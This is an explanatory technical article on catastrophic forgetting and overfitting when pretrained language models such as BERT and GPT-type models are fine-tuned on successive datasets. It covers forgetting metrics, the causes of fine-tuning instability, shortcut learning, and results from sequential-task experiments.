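# Catastrophic forgetting in pretrained language models: why they overfit and forget when fine-tuned on successive datasets

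## Fine-tuning, overfitting and forgetting: the basic terms and measures

Catastrophic forgetting is a large drop in a neural network's performance on earlier data or tasks when it trains on new ones. It affects pretrained language models, which have already learned to predict missing or next words on a large body of text. Developers adapt such a model to a particular use by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. The model may then overfit, meaning that it fits the small dataset in ways that do not carry over to new examples, and it may lose abilities it had before. Both problems are common, and a developer who fine-tunes on several datasets in turn risks both each time.

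### Two families of pretrained model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, so "bank" gets a different vector next to "river" than next to "loan". The output layer turns the final vectors into scores for classes or words. The network stores what it has learned in its weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers in all these layers.

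BERT and GPT-type models differ in what they predict during pretraining. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learns by filling in missing words. In an example from *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026), "early" and "worm" are missing from "The early bird catches the worm", and the model must restore them from the words on both sides. GPT-type models predict the next word using only the words to its left.

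BERT outputs vectors, which a classifier must turn into an answer. To sort restaurant reviews into positive and negative, a developer replaces the layer that predicted the missing words with a new, untrained classifier and trains it on labeled reviews, usually adjusting the layers underneath as well. The next task needs another classifier, or more classes in the existing one. A GPT-type model keeps its output layer and writes "positive" as the next word, so every task uses the same layer. It can often do this from a written instruction alone, and such prompting cannot cause forgetting because it doesn't change the weights.

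### One step of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning consists of many small steps. The training program draws a batch of examples, say 32 reviews, and the model computes a probability for each possible label. The loss is a number for how wrong the model was. Classifiers and language models normally use the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer: a probability of 0.8 costs 0.22, a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. For models that answer in text, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning in language models, write the fine-tuning loss as

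$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)$$

where $x_i$ is an instruction, $y_i$ the desired response, $N$ the number of such pairs and $\theta$ the whole set of weights.

The program next computes the gradient, which gives for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. It then moves all the weights a little in the opposite direction:

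$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ controls the size of each weight update. An epoch is one pass through the dataset. With 1,000 reviews and batches of 32, an epoch takes 32 steps.

The loss in this update is computed only on the new data. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (Sodhani, Faramarzi and colleagues, 2022) attributes forgetting to this restriction. Once training moves to a second task, the objective no longer includes the first task, so nothing prevents weight changes that ruin performance on it.

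### Overfitting is not forgetting

Ideally, training would minimize a model's expected loss over all the examples a task could produce. That loss can't be computed, so training instead minimizes the average loss over the available examples. A model overfits when its loss on the training examples keeps falling while its loss on new examples of the same task stops falling or rises.

If a model labels 99% of its training reviews correctly but only 80% of new reviews, the gap is a sign of overfitting. This can happen even in a model that had no earlier task to forget. Detecting it means comparing the model's accuracy on two sets of examples at the same point in time. A model can also forget without overfitting. For example, it may label new reviews very well while its accuracy at sorting news articles by topic, which it learned last month, has dropped from 85% to 60%. Detecting that drop requires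 testing the model on the same set of articles at two different times.

Studies that report "forgetting" may also have measured different things. In the oldest sense, a model gets worse at a task it was fine-tuned on earlier, such as the news topics. A pretrained model can also get worse at its pretraining objective, predicting ordinary text. Or it can lose general knowledge and abilities, such as reasoning, following instructions and working in several languages, even if no fine-tuning dataset taught them as tasks. *Replay on Demand* (2026) measures text prediction by the loss on held-out general text and tests abilities separately with multiple-choice tasks, because one can change without a matching change in the other. *GeRe* (2025) scores a model after 15 fine-tuning tasks both on those tasks and on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

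Fine-tuning can weaken some general abilities while improving others. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model further on legal data. Its score on a broad knowledge test rose by 0.4% and its score for following instructions by 0.7%, but its robustness across languages fell by 16.4%. Measuring only the first two would have missed the forgetting. In *Thomson*, a developers' report on adapting open models for legal and tax work, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) observe that large models rarely collapse the way small networks did, and instead lose specific abilities slowly. Their own large model, for example, raised the starting model's overall average from 73.0 to 78.5, but its coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9.

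### Where the problem comes from

Researchers expected some forgetting from the start, but thought it might be mild. In 1986, Hinton and colleagues supposed that the effects of a new task's many small weight changes on old tasks would mostly cancel out, according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024).

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed that a neural network can lose what it has learned when it is trained on something new. They taught a small network 17 addition problems involving one (1 + 1, 2 + 1 and so on) until it answered all of them correctly, then trained it on 17 problems involving two. After a single round of the new problems, the network could no longer answer the old ones. Even its answers to 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets, got worse. Roger Ratcliff found the same in 1990 with models of recognition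 memory, and adding more units to the network did not help. People forget too, but far less, which is why McCloskey and Cohen chose the word "catastrophic".

A network that could not retain two sets of data when trained on them one after the other could often learn both when they were mixed together. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) built a theory of the brain on this. Such networks discover the structure that many items share only if they learn each item gradually and interleaved with the others. The paper proposed that the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and then reinstates them, a little at a time, for the neocortex, which learns slowly. Replay, the practice of mixing old examples into new training, works on the same principle.

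Fine-tuning a model on successive datasets involves a trade-off known as the stability-plasticity dilemma. Plasticity is the ability to learn new things, and stability is the ability to retain what was learned before. Freezing all the weights makes a network perfectly stable but prevents it from learning, while updating them without constraint on new data may erase everything it learned earlier.

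There were decent reasons to hope that pretraining would ease the dilemma. The networks of 1989 started from random weights, whereas people bring prior knowledge to a new task. Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington argued in 1993, with supporting simulations, that a network that has first learned the regularities of a structured domain such as English needs little change to learn a new item, because the item mostly resembles what it already knows. Fine-tuning datasets are also small compared with the pretraining text, and Xiao and Zhu describe fine-tuning as adjusting the weights only slightly. Pretraining could also reduce overfitting, because a model that starts from useful vectors has less to learn from a few hundred examples. These hopes were only partly fulfilled. In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) still found severe drops on old tasks when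 they fine-tuned BERT and its relative RoBERTa on one task after another and scored the models' own answers.

### What the model is told at test time

How much a model seems to forget depends heavily on how it is tested. In an example from van de Ven and colleagues, a network first learns to tell pianos from guitars, and later saxophones from violins. In task-incremental learning, the tester tells the network which task each example belongs to, so when shown a piano it only has to choose between piano and guitar. In class-incremental learning, the network isn't told the task and must choose among all four instruments, although it never trained on pianos and violins together.

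Researchers usually compare a method with two reference points. The lower one is sequential fine-tuning, in which the model trains on one dataset after another with no access to the earlier ones and no protection against forgetting. The upper one is joint training on all the datasets at once. A method can still outperform joint training, because tasks trained together can interfere with each other.

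van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, show how far apart the two settings lie. They split a set of handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each and trained a small image network on them.

| Average accuracy over five tasks | Task-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 87.19% | 19.90% |
| Joint training | 99.66% | 97.94% |

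A network that recognized only the last two digits, but recognized them perfectly, would score about 20%, so the class-incremental figure means that the network almost completely forgot the first four tasks. With the hint, forgetting on the same sequence of tasks looks moderate. A forgetting figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the setting in which it was measured.

### Measuring it

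The standard measures come from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. After each of $T$ tasks they test the model on all $T$ of them. Let $R_{i,j}$ be the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$, and $b_j$ the accuracy on task $j$ of the untrained network. Then

$$\text{Average accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}R_{T,i}$$

$$\text{Backward transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i}-R_{i,i}\right)$$

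$$\text{Forward transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\left(R_{i-1,i}-b_i\right)$$

Backward transfer is the change in a model's accuracy on each earlier task between the point just after it learned that task and the end of training. It is negative when the model has forgotten and positive when learning later tasks has improved its accuracy on earlier ones. Forward transfer measures how much training on earlier tasks improves a model's performance on a task it has not yet trained on.

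Here is an invented run with three two-class tasks, in percent:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After task 1 | 90 | 56 | 51 |
| After task 2 | 70 | 88 | 54 |
| After task 3 | 60 | 75 | 92 |

Average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row, (60 + 75 + 92) / 3 = 75.7. Accuracy on task 1 has fallen 30 points since the model learned it, and accuracy on task 2 has fallen 13, so backward transfer is (−30 − 13) / 2 = −21.5. This excludes task 3 because no task followed it. Forward transfer is (6 + 4) / 2 = 5.

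Some papers instead report a "forgetting measure", which Sodhani and colleagues define as the best earlier accuracy on a task minus its final accuracy. In this run it is 21.5, which is backward transfer with the sign reversed. If accuracy on task 1 had risen to 93 after the second round of training, the forgetting measure would be 23, but backward transfer would still be −21.5.

Average accuracy and backward transfer can each mislead when read alone. Average accuracy doesn't distinguish forgetting an old task from failing to learn a new one. A model that scores 100% on one of two tasks and 0% on the other averages 50% in either case. Backward transfer can look good for a model that learned little, because it had little to forget. When Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained networks on 20 tasks of rotated digits, giving each task its own small network produced a backward transfer of zero, but average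 accuracy was only 56% after one epoch per task. For a single network trained on the tasks in sequence, going from one epoch per task to five lowered average accuracy from 53% to 43% and backward transfer from −8 to −40 points. On shuffled data from all the tasks, the same extra epochs raised accuracy from 83% to 89%.

The term "forward transfer" covers several formulas, so it needs even more care. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) compares the accuracy on a newly learned task with the accuracy of a separate model trained on that task alone. Kim and colleagues subtract the accuracy just before training on a task from the accuracy just after. If separate models scored 89 on task 2 and 92 on task 3, the invented run would have a forward transfer of 5 by the original formula, −0.5 by the comparison with separate models and 35 by the before-and-after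 version.

Measured forgetting also depends on which part of the model is tested. Kim and colleagues found that backward transfer was strongly negative at the output layer but often close to zero when they trained a new classifier on the frozen model (a linear probe).

These formulas do not fit general abilities well, because the model did not learn those abilities at a particular point in the sequence. Researchers therefore compare the fine-tuned model with the one they started from. Thede and colleagues express each change as a percentage of the original score and call only losses above 20% "catastrophic". On that scale, the legal model's 16.4% drop across languages is "major".

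## Why fine-tuning goes wrong on small datasets

Fine-tuning can go wrong on a single dataset, even if the model hasn't been fine-tuned on any others. Sometimes the model never learns the task and does no better than guessing, and sometimes it overfits. In 2020 two groups showed that these problems have different causes and different solutions. After BERT's release in 2018, researchers had tended to treat them as one problem and to blame it on having too few examples.

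### Early reports of instability

Devlin and colleagues (2018), who introduced BERT, reported that fine-tuning its larger version, BERT-large, was sometimes unstable on small datasets. BERT-large has 24 layers and 340 million weights. They got around the problem by fine-tuning several times and keeping the run that did best on validation data. All the runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the new classifier.

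Most of the evidence comes from GLUE, a collection of English language tests:

| Dataset | Question | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | Does one sentence follow from another? | 2,500 |
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | 3,700 |
| STS-B | How similar are two sentences? | 5,700 |
| CoLA | Is a sentence grammatical? | 8,500 |
| QNLI | Does a sentence answer a question? | 105,000 |
| MNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 392,000 |

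In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-large 2,100 times on four GLUE datasets, changing only the random seed. On RTE and MRPC, the results fell into two clusters. Some runs learned the task, and others failed, ending near the score of always guessing the most common class. The classifier's starting weights and the order of the examples contributed about equally to the variation in results, although the classifier has only 2,048 weights.

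Researchers attributed the failures to small datasets and forgetting. Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018), in *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, worried that a model fine-tuned on little data might overfit or lose what it had learned in pretraining. Their remedy was intermediate-task training, in which the model trains on a large labeled dataset such as MNLI before training on the small one. On a movie-review dataset cut to 5,000 examples, this reduced failed runs from five to one.

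Lee, Cho and Kang (2019), in *Mixout*, noted that fine-tuning BERT-large sometimes fails on datasets with fewer than 10,000 examples, and tried to keep the model close to its pretrained state. At each training step, their method picks neurons at random with probability $p$ and temporarily gives their outgoing weights the pretrained values. For an idealized, bowl-shaped loss they proved that the average loss under Mixout is at least

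$$\mathcal{L}(w) + \frac{m\,p}{2(1-p)}\,\lVert w - w_{\text{pre}}\rVert^2$$

where $w$ are the current weights, $w_{\text{pre}}$ the pretrained ones and $m$ a positive number that depends on how sharply the bowl curves. Mixout therefore acts like a penalty on moving away from the pretrained weights. The factor $p/(1-p)$ is 0.11 at $p = 0.1$ and 9 at $p = 0.9$.

On CoLA, Mixout cut failed runs from seven out of 20 to one. The average score (a correlation multiplied by 100, so guessing scores 0) rose from 38.8 to as much as 57.9. The best of the 20 runs barely improved, from 63.3 to 63.8 at the same setting. So Mixout helped mostly by preventing failed runs. Lee and colleagues suspected that it worked by reducing forgetting, but any method that prevented failed runs would have produced this pattern.

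### Oversized first steps

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-Sample BERT Fine-Tuning*, traced many of the failures to a missing line in the training program. Most programs don't use the plain gradient update but an optimizer called Adam, which keeps running averages of the gradient $g_t$ and of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

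It then moves each weight by the learning rate times $m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$. The usual settings are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$. Both averages start at zero, so both are too small at first, and $v_t$ takes much longer to catch up. At step 1, $m_1$ is $0.1\,g_1$ and $\sqrt{v_1}$ is about $0.032\,|g_1|$, so the weight moves by 3.2 times the learning rate instead of once. The original Adam algorithm prevents this with a bias correction, which amounts to multiplying the learning rate by

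$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^{\,t}}}{1-\beta_1^{\,t}}$$

The BERT code left the correction out, and several widely used software libraries copied it.

| Step $t$ | Correction factor | Uncorrected step, relative to the corrected one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 3.2 times as large |
| 10 | 0.15 | 6.5 times |
| 100 | 0.31 | 3.2 times |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 1.3 times |

This hardly matters on a large dataset. Three epochs on MNLI in batches of 32 take about 37,000 steps, and the factor is close to 1 for nearly all of them. Three epochs on RTE take only about 234 steps. The standard schedule raises the learning rate from zero over the first tenth of training (the warmup) and then lowers it, so on RTE the rate peaks around step 23. At that point the uncorrected step is six times as large as it should be, and even the last step is more than twice as large as it should be.

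Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large with 50 seeds on each of the four small datasets. Without the correction, 48% of the RTE runs stayed below 55% accuracy, where always giving the more common answer scores 53%. With the correction, results varied far less on all four datasets. The uncorrected runs also had a higher loss on their training examples, so they were underfitting rather than overfitting.

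The usual three epochs, which are only 96 steps with 1,000 examples, were also too short. When Zhang and colleagues cut MNLI to 1,000 examples and trained the model longer, choosing among lengths of 200 to 3,200 steps, average accuracy rose from 52.2% to 67.5%, and the standard deviation across seeds fell from 4.2 to 1.1. These runs already used the corrected Adam. Longer training did not help on the full CoLA dataset, where the average went from 63.0 to 62.4.

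Zhang and colleagues also improved results by giving between one and six of the top layers new random weights before fine-tuning. On the 1,000 MNLI examples, this alone raised accuracy from 52.2% to 66.4% in three epochs, and combining it with longer training raised accuracy to 68.8%. They concluded that the top layers had become too specialized in the pretraining task to be a good starting point. The improvement suggests that loss of pretrained knowledge wasn't what made runs fail, since deleting some of that knowledge in advance should then have lowered accuracy.

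### Which comes first, failure or forgetting

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, tested both older explanations. To test dataset size, they drew 1,000 examples each from CoLA, MRPC and QNLI and fine-tuned BERT-large with 25 seeds on each sample. With three epochs, many more runs failed than on the full datasets. They then trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as three epochs on the full dataset would take, which for QNLI meant more than 300 passes through the examples. One run failed on CoLA and none failed on MRPC or QNLI. The earlier failures therefore came from training for too few steps, though having few examples still made the models score lower on new examples than models trained on the full datasets.

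To test forgetting, Mosbach and colleagues took three failed and three successful runs on RTE and measured how well each model could still fill in missing words in Wikipedia text. They used perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which is lower for better predictions. The failed models had become much worse at filling in words. The researchers then put the pretrained weights back into the top layer, then the top two, and so on. After they had restored about 10 of the 24 layers, the model could predict words again, so the damage was in the upper layers. The successful models had also lost some of this ability in their upper layers, but far less.

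Failure and forgetting do occur together, but Mosbach and colleagues argue that failure comes first. Forgetting normally comes from learning something new, and the failed models had learned nothing new. Their training loss stayed near 0.69, the loss from giving both answers a probability of 50%. The gradients also support this argument. In a failed run, they nearly vanished in the lower layers but stayed large in the top layers, so training kept changing the top layers without making progress on the task. That would ruin the upper layers and leave the lower ones intact, which is the damage the researchers found. In a successful run, the gradients were also small at first but then grew, and by the end they were nearly 100 times larger than in the failed run.

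The word-prediction test covers only six models on one dataset, so it is weak evidence by itself. A fix that does nothing to protect old knowledge also works, which strengthens the case that forgetting does not cause failed runs. Mosbach and colleagues recommend Adam with bias correction, a small learning rate and 20 epochs instead of three. On CoLA, over 25 seeds, this lowered the standard deviation from 25.6 to 1.8 and raised the average score from 45.6 to 62.1, while the best run improved only from 64.6 to 65.3. Like Mixout, the method helped mainly by eliminating failed runs.

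Fine-tuning can still fail with the bias correction. In *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, Du and Nguyen (2023) used the corrected Adam but raised the learning rate to produce failures (for BERT-large, from 0.00002 to 0.00005). Between 9 and 13 of every 20 runs failed. Leaving out the correction and using a high learning rate are probably best seen as two ways of taking steps that are too large early in training. The learning rate also affects how much a model forgets.

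### The older cures, tested again

If oversized steps caused most of the failures, methods meant to prevent forgetting should help little once Adam is corrected. Zhang and colleagues found roughly this. With the corrected optimizer, Mixout scored 90.4 on MRPC, against 90.8 for ordinary fine-tuning. A simpler method that pulls the weights back toward their pretrained values at every step scored 69.6% on RTE, against 69.5% for ordinary fine-tuning.

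Intermediate-task training still helped. Training on MNLI before RTE raised RTE accuracy from 69.5% to 81.8%. Much of this gain probably comes from the extra labeled data, because MNLI is nearly the same task as RTE and has over 150 times as many examples. On MRPC, a less similar task, the gain was one point.

Du and Nguyen retested the methods with ten seeds each and got more mixed results. On RTE, Mixout increased the standard deviation of accuracy from 1.8 to 3.2 points, and pulling the weights toward their pretrained values increased it to 5.6, but on CoLA, Mixout reduced it from 5.5 to 1.9. Reinitializing the top layers was the only method that made fine-tuning more stable on every measure they used. Some of these measures compared the models' individual answers, because two models with equal accuracy can be wrong about different examples. On RTE, pairs of ordinarily fine-tuned models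 disagreed on about 14% of the test examples, compared with 10% for pairs with reinitialized top layers.

It is less clear why the top layers cause trouble. *Noise Stability Regularization for Improving BERT Fine-tuning* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2021) found that small random disturbances added inside BERT-large faded in the lower layers but had erratic effects in the upper ones. Penalizing this sensitivity raised average accuracy on RTE from 70.1% to 73.3% over 25 seeds, compared with 71.4% for Mixout. The gain is modest, and ordinary fine-tuning already worked fairly reliably in this setting.

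### The overfitting that remains

Preventing failed runs does not prevent severe overfitting. With the recipe of Mosbach and colleagues, BERT-large reaches a training loss close to zero on RTE, so it gets nearly all its training examples right, but its accuracy on new examples averages 67.3%.

Mosbach and colleagues write that overfitting is not an issue, but their claim applies only to accuracy. They compared 450 models fine-tuned on RTE with different seeds and settings, and accuracy on new examples did not fall even when the training loss was as low as 0.00001, so stopping earlier would not have improved it. Accuracy counts only whether the top answer is right. The loss on new examples can still rise, because it penalizes mistakes more heavily when the model is more confident in them.

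Models with the same training loss also differed noticeably in their accuracy on new examples. Some of that variation comes from the small test sets. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) covers 1,000 runs each of BERT-large and the smaller BERT-base on MRPC. For BERT-base, it reports a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set but estimates it would be only 0.21 on unlimited new data. For BERT-large, the figures are 2.24 and 2.08, so some seeds do produce better models than others.

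Trying many seeds and keeping the best therefore does little for a stable model. The BERT-base runs in the top 15% on validation data beat the average by only 0.09 points on test data. Even for BERT-large, choosing the best run can overfit the validation set. Dodge and colleagues reached 77.3% on RTE with the best of 625 runs, compared with about 70% in earlier publications, but they chose and scored that run on the same 277 examples. Zhang and colleagues found that the expected test score begins to fall when a developer selects among too many runs, and they recommend five or ten.

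### Cues that work in only one dataset

A model can also do well on new examples from its own dataset and still have learned the wrong thing. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base 100 times on MNLI, changing only the seed. On new MNLI examples all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that expose three shortcuts:

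- **Word overlap:** assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. "The doctor was paid by the actor" would then imply "The doctor paid the actor".
- **Subsequence:** assuming that a sentence implies any unbroken stretch of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** assuming that a sentence implies every complete phrase in it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept".

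Such cues often give the right answer in MNLI, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal that a model relies on them. On sentence pairs that only swapped the subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. A score of 0% means the model predicted for every pair that the second sentence follows from the first.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in many different solutions that fit the data equally well. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, later found evidence of this in the models' weights. They took pairs of fine-tuned models and measured the loss at points on the straight line between their weights. Within some groups of models the loss stayed low, but between groups it rose partway along the line. The groups also generalized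 differently. On unfamiliar data, one group of models fine-tuned on MNLI behaved as if word order did not matter, while another relied on cues from sentence structure.

MNLI has 392,000 examples, so a shortage of data can't fully explain these shortcuts. A model learns them when too few of its training examples contradict them. A small dataset will usually contain even fewer such examples, which should make the problem worse, but the experiments on MNLI did not test this.

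*Advancing Semantic Caching for LLMs with Domain-Specific Embeddings and Synthetic Data* (Gill, Cechmanek and colleagues, 2025) reports the same kind of narrowness. The researchers fine-tuned ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT with 149 million weights, on pairs of questions from Quora. They wanted it to recognize when two questions mean the same, so that a service can reuse an earlier answer. After six epochs, its precision, the share of pairs marked as duplicates that really were duplicates, had risen by 22% on new Quora pairs but fallen by 8% on medical questions, compared with the model before fine-tuning.

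Gill and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting. The dataset was again large, with 323,491 training pairs. When they trained for a single epoch and capped the size of the gradients, precision on the medical questions rose by 4% instead. They present the two settings together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

### Repeated data in generative models

According to *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026), early large generative models mostly went through their pretraining text once, because studies had found that repeated text encouraged memorization and harmed generalization. Opinion has since shifted as high-quality text has become scarce. For example, the developers of Microsoft's Phi-4 reported gains from up to 12 epochs on synthetic data.

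The case for repetition can be much stronger in fine-tuning. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained three pretrained models on worked solutions with long chains of reasoning. Every run below had 51,200 updates, each on one example, but some runs used many examples once and others used a few examples many times. The scores are average accuracies on two mathematics competitions and a graduate-level science test.

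| Epochs | Different examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

If anything, the comparison favored the single epoch, because Kopiczko and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best for it. The result also goes beyond the BERT experiments, where small datasets needed more epochs because three epochs gave too few steps. Here every row has the same number of steps, so repetition itself made the difference.

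Much of the gain from repetition seems to come from learning to finish an answer. Olmo3 completed 24% of its answers within the length limit after one epoch and 89% after 32. Unfinished answers count as wrong, so the single-epoch model scored 11.5% on the four-option science test, below the 25% expected from guessing. Olmo3 also learned about as well from worked solutions with a wrong final answer as from correct ones. The models may have mainly learned how to carry a long argument through to the end, which a few hundred examples can demonstrate. If so, repetition may help less when the aim is to teach new facts.

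The BERT-era advice to train until the training loss is almost zero is therefore only partly right. The generative models improved until about the point where they had memorized their training examples, even though their loss on new examples kept rising. After that, Olmo3 stayed level, but Qwen3-8B lost about 7 points between 16 and 128 epochs, and Qwen3-4B lost more than half its score after peaking at 8 epochs. How soon overfitting starts depends partly on the amount of data, and researchers have since fitted a law to this relation. Developers still have to check accuracy on new examples during training, because neither the training loss nor the loss on new examples would have identified the best stopping point for all three models.

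The finding that oversized early steps can ruin a run concerns the optimizer and is not specific to BERT. Generative models avoid one source of BERT's instability because they don't need a new classifier with random weights. Kopiczko and colleagues also found that generative models forgot no more after many epochs on a few examples than after one epoch on many. This comparison is between two fine-tuned models, however, so both may have lost abilities that the pretrained model had.

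## How much pretrained models forget

Without a method to reduce forgetting, a pretrained model may lose anywhere from a few percent of its earlier performance to nearly all of it. Near-total losses occur mainly in BERT classifiers trained on several datasets in sequence. Large generative models usually lose less, and how much they lose varies widely between abilities.

### Five datasets in sequence

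In *Episodic Memory in Lifelong Language Learning* (2019), de Masson d'Autume, Ruder and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on five text-classification datasets, one after another, in a test that later studies have reused. AGNews contains news articles on four topics, DBPedia contains Wikipedia articles in 14 categories, and Yahoo contains questions in ten categories. Yelp and Amazon both contain customer reviews and share the same five ratings, so there are 33 classes in total. The model trained on 115,000 examples from each dataset and saw each example once. The input didn't indicate which dataset an example came from, so a single classifier had to choose among all 33 classes, much as in class-incremental learning.

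The table shows accuracy at the end of the sequence for one of the four dataset orders tested. The model learned the datasets in the order listed, from top to bottom.

| Dataset | Sequential fine-tuning | With replay | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1.1% | 38.2% | 50.3% |
| AGNews | 0.0% | 83.9% | 94.0% |
| DBPedia | 0.0% | 95.4% | 95.9% |
| Amazon | 4.3% | 50.3% | 58.8% |
| Yahoo | 68.7% | 67.9% | 67.1% |

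Random guessing among 33 classes would be right about 3% of the time, so a score of zero means the model had practically stopped predicting the old classes.

Replaying a few stored examples reversed much of this forgetting. After every 10,000 new examples, the training program drew 100 stored examples at random and made one update on them. This added 57 updates to the about 18,000 ordinary ones over the whole sequence. Averaged over the four orders, accuracy rose from 18.4% to 57.8%, compared with 73.6% for joint training.

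How much the model forgot depended on which dataset came next. In the order shown above, Yahoo followed Amazon, and accuracy on Amazon collapsed. In another order, Yelp came last, right after Amazon, and the model still scored 57.9% on Amazon, close to the 60.1% of a model trained on Amazon alone. Amazon and Yelp are both review datasets and share the same classes.

Some of the low scores seem to reflect a failure to learn rather than forgetting. In the training order that ended with DBPedia, the unprotected model scored only 8.1% on DBPedia, even though it had just been trained on it. A model trained on DBPedia alone reached only 30.5%. Leaving that order out raises the average for sequential fine-tuning from 18.4% to 23.1%, which is still very low.

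The full method of de Masson d'Autume and colleagues adds a step at test time. For each test example, the program finds the 32 most similar stored examples, fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on them for 30 steps, and discards the copy after it has answered. This brought the average to 70.6%, but it slows every prediction. *How Relevant is Selective Memory Population in Lifelong Language Learning?* (2022) keeps the 1% replay rate but leaves the extra step out of its main experiments, because they are meant to test how the choice of stored examples affects generalization.

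### Question answering

The same researchers found much milder forgetting when the new datasets brought no new classes. They trained BERT on four question-answering datasets, in which the model had to mark where the answer to a question starts and ends in a passage. They scored it with F1, which measures how much the marked words overlap with the correct answer. BERT averaged 53.1 when fine-tuned on the datasets in sequence and 67.8 when trained on them jointly, a gap of about 15 points, compared with 55 in text classification.

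The order of training mattered again. The model scored about 85 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, when it was trained on SQuAD last. When training continued with QuAC, in which a student questions a teacher in a dialogue, the model's final SQuAD score was 45.6.

Earlier that year, Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, trained BERT on SQuAD and then on either TriviaQA or MNLI. The SQuAD score fell quickly in both cases. MNLI has its own output layer, so training on it didn't change SQuAD's output layer, and the drop after MNLI training must have come from changes in the layers below. The researchers tried a wide range of learning rates, but none let the model learn the new task well and keep its SQuAD score.

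When BERT learned SQuAD, TriviaQA and MNLI in that order, training on MNLI lowered its TriviaQA score but did not lower its SQuAD score further, so forgetting did not simply build up with each new task. Limited network capacity can't explain the losses, because BERT trained jointly on seven datasets scored 85.4 on SQuAD, only about a point below its score after training on SQuAD alone.

### Facts from pretraining

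BERT also loses facts it learned in pretraining. Wallat, Singh and Anand (2021), in *BERTnesia*, tested this with tens of thousands of sentences, each missing one word, such as "The capital of Germany is ___". Because a fact may be readable from a middle layer but not from the top one, they trained a separate word-predicting layer on top of each of BERT's 12 layers, leaving BERT itself frozen.

They counted a fact as forgotten if BERT could supply the word from at least one layer before fine-tuning and from none afterwards, and as newly learned if the reverse was true. Both figures below are percentages of the facts BERT knew at the start, averaged over four sets of facts.

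| Fine-tuning task | Text | Forgotten | Newly learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking answers in a passage | SQuAD 1.1 | 55% | 16% |
| The same, with some unanswerable questions | SQuAD 2 | 53% | 19% |
| Filling in missing words | SQuAD 1.1 | 24% | 22% |
| Filling in missing words | MS MARCO | 42% | 31% |
| Ranking passages by relevance | MS MARCO | 35% | 17% |

Training BERT to mark answers in SQuAD passages made it forget more than twice as many facts as training it to fill in missing words in the same text. Using a large dataset did not prevent forgetting. BERT forgot more facts when trained to fill in missing words in MS MARCO, which has 8.8 million passages, than when trained on the same task with SQuAD.

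Some of this turnover is probably noise, because the model's top guess can switch between two words of nearly equal probability. Still, the counts reveal forgetting that an average would miss. The model that filled in missing words on SQuAD got better at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text, with its loss falling from 2.12 to 1.76, but it forgot roughly a quarter of the facts.

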